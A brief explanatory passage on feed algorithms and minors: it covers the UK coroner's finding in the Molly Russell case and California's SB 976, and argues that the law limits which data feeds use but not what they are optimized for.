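In 2022, a coroner in the United Kingdom found that feed algorithms had shown 14-year-old Molly Russell harmful material she had not requested, and that such content contributed to her death. A coroner's finding does not oblige a platform to change its ranking. A California law on addictive feeds, SB 976, restricts platforms from using minors' personal data to recommend posts without a parent's consent. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of it. The law limits the data a feed can use but not what the feed is optimized for, so a platform could comply and still rank by engagement, for example by showing every child the posts with the most comments overall.
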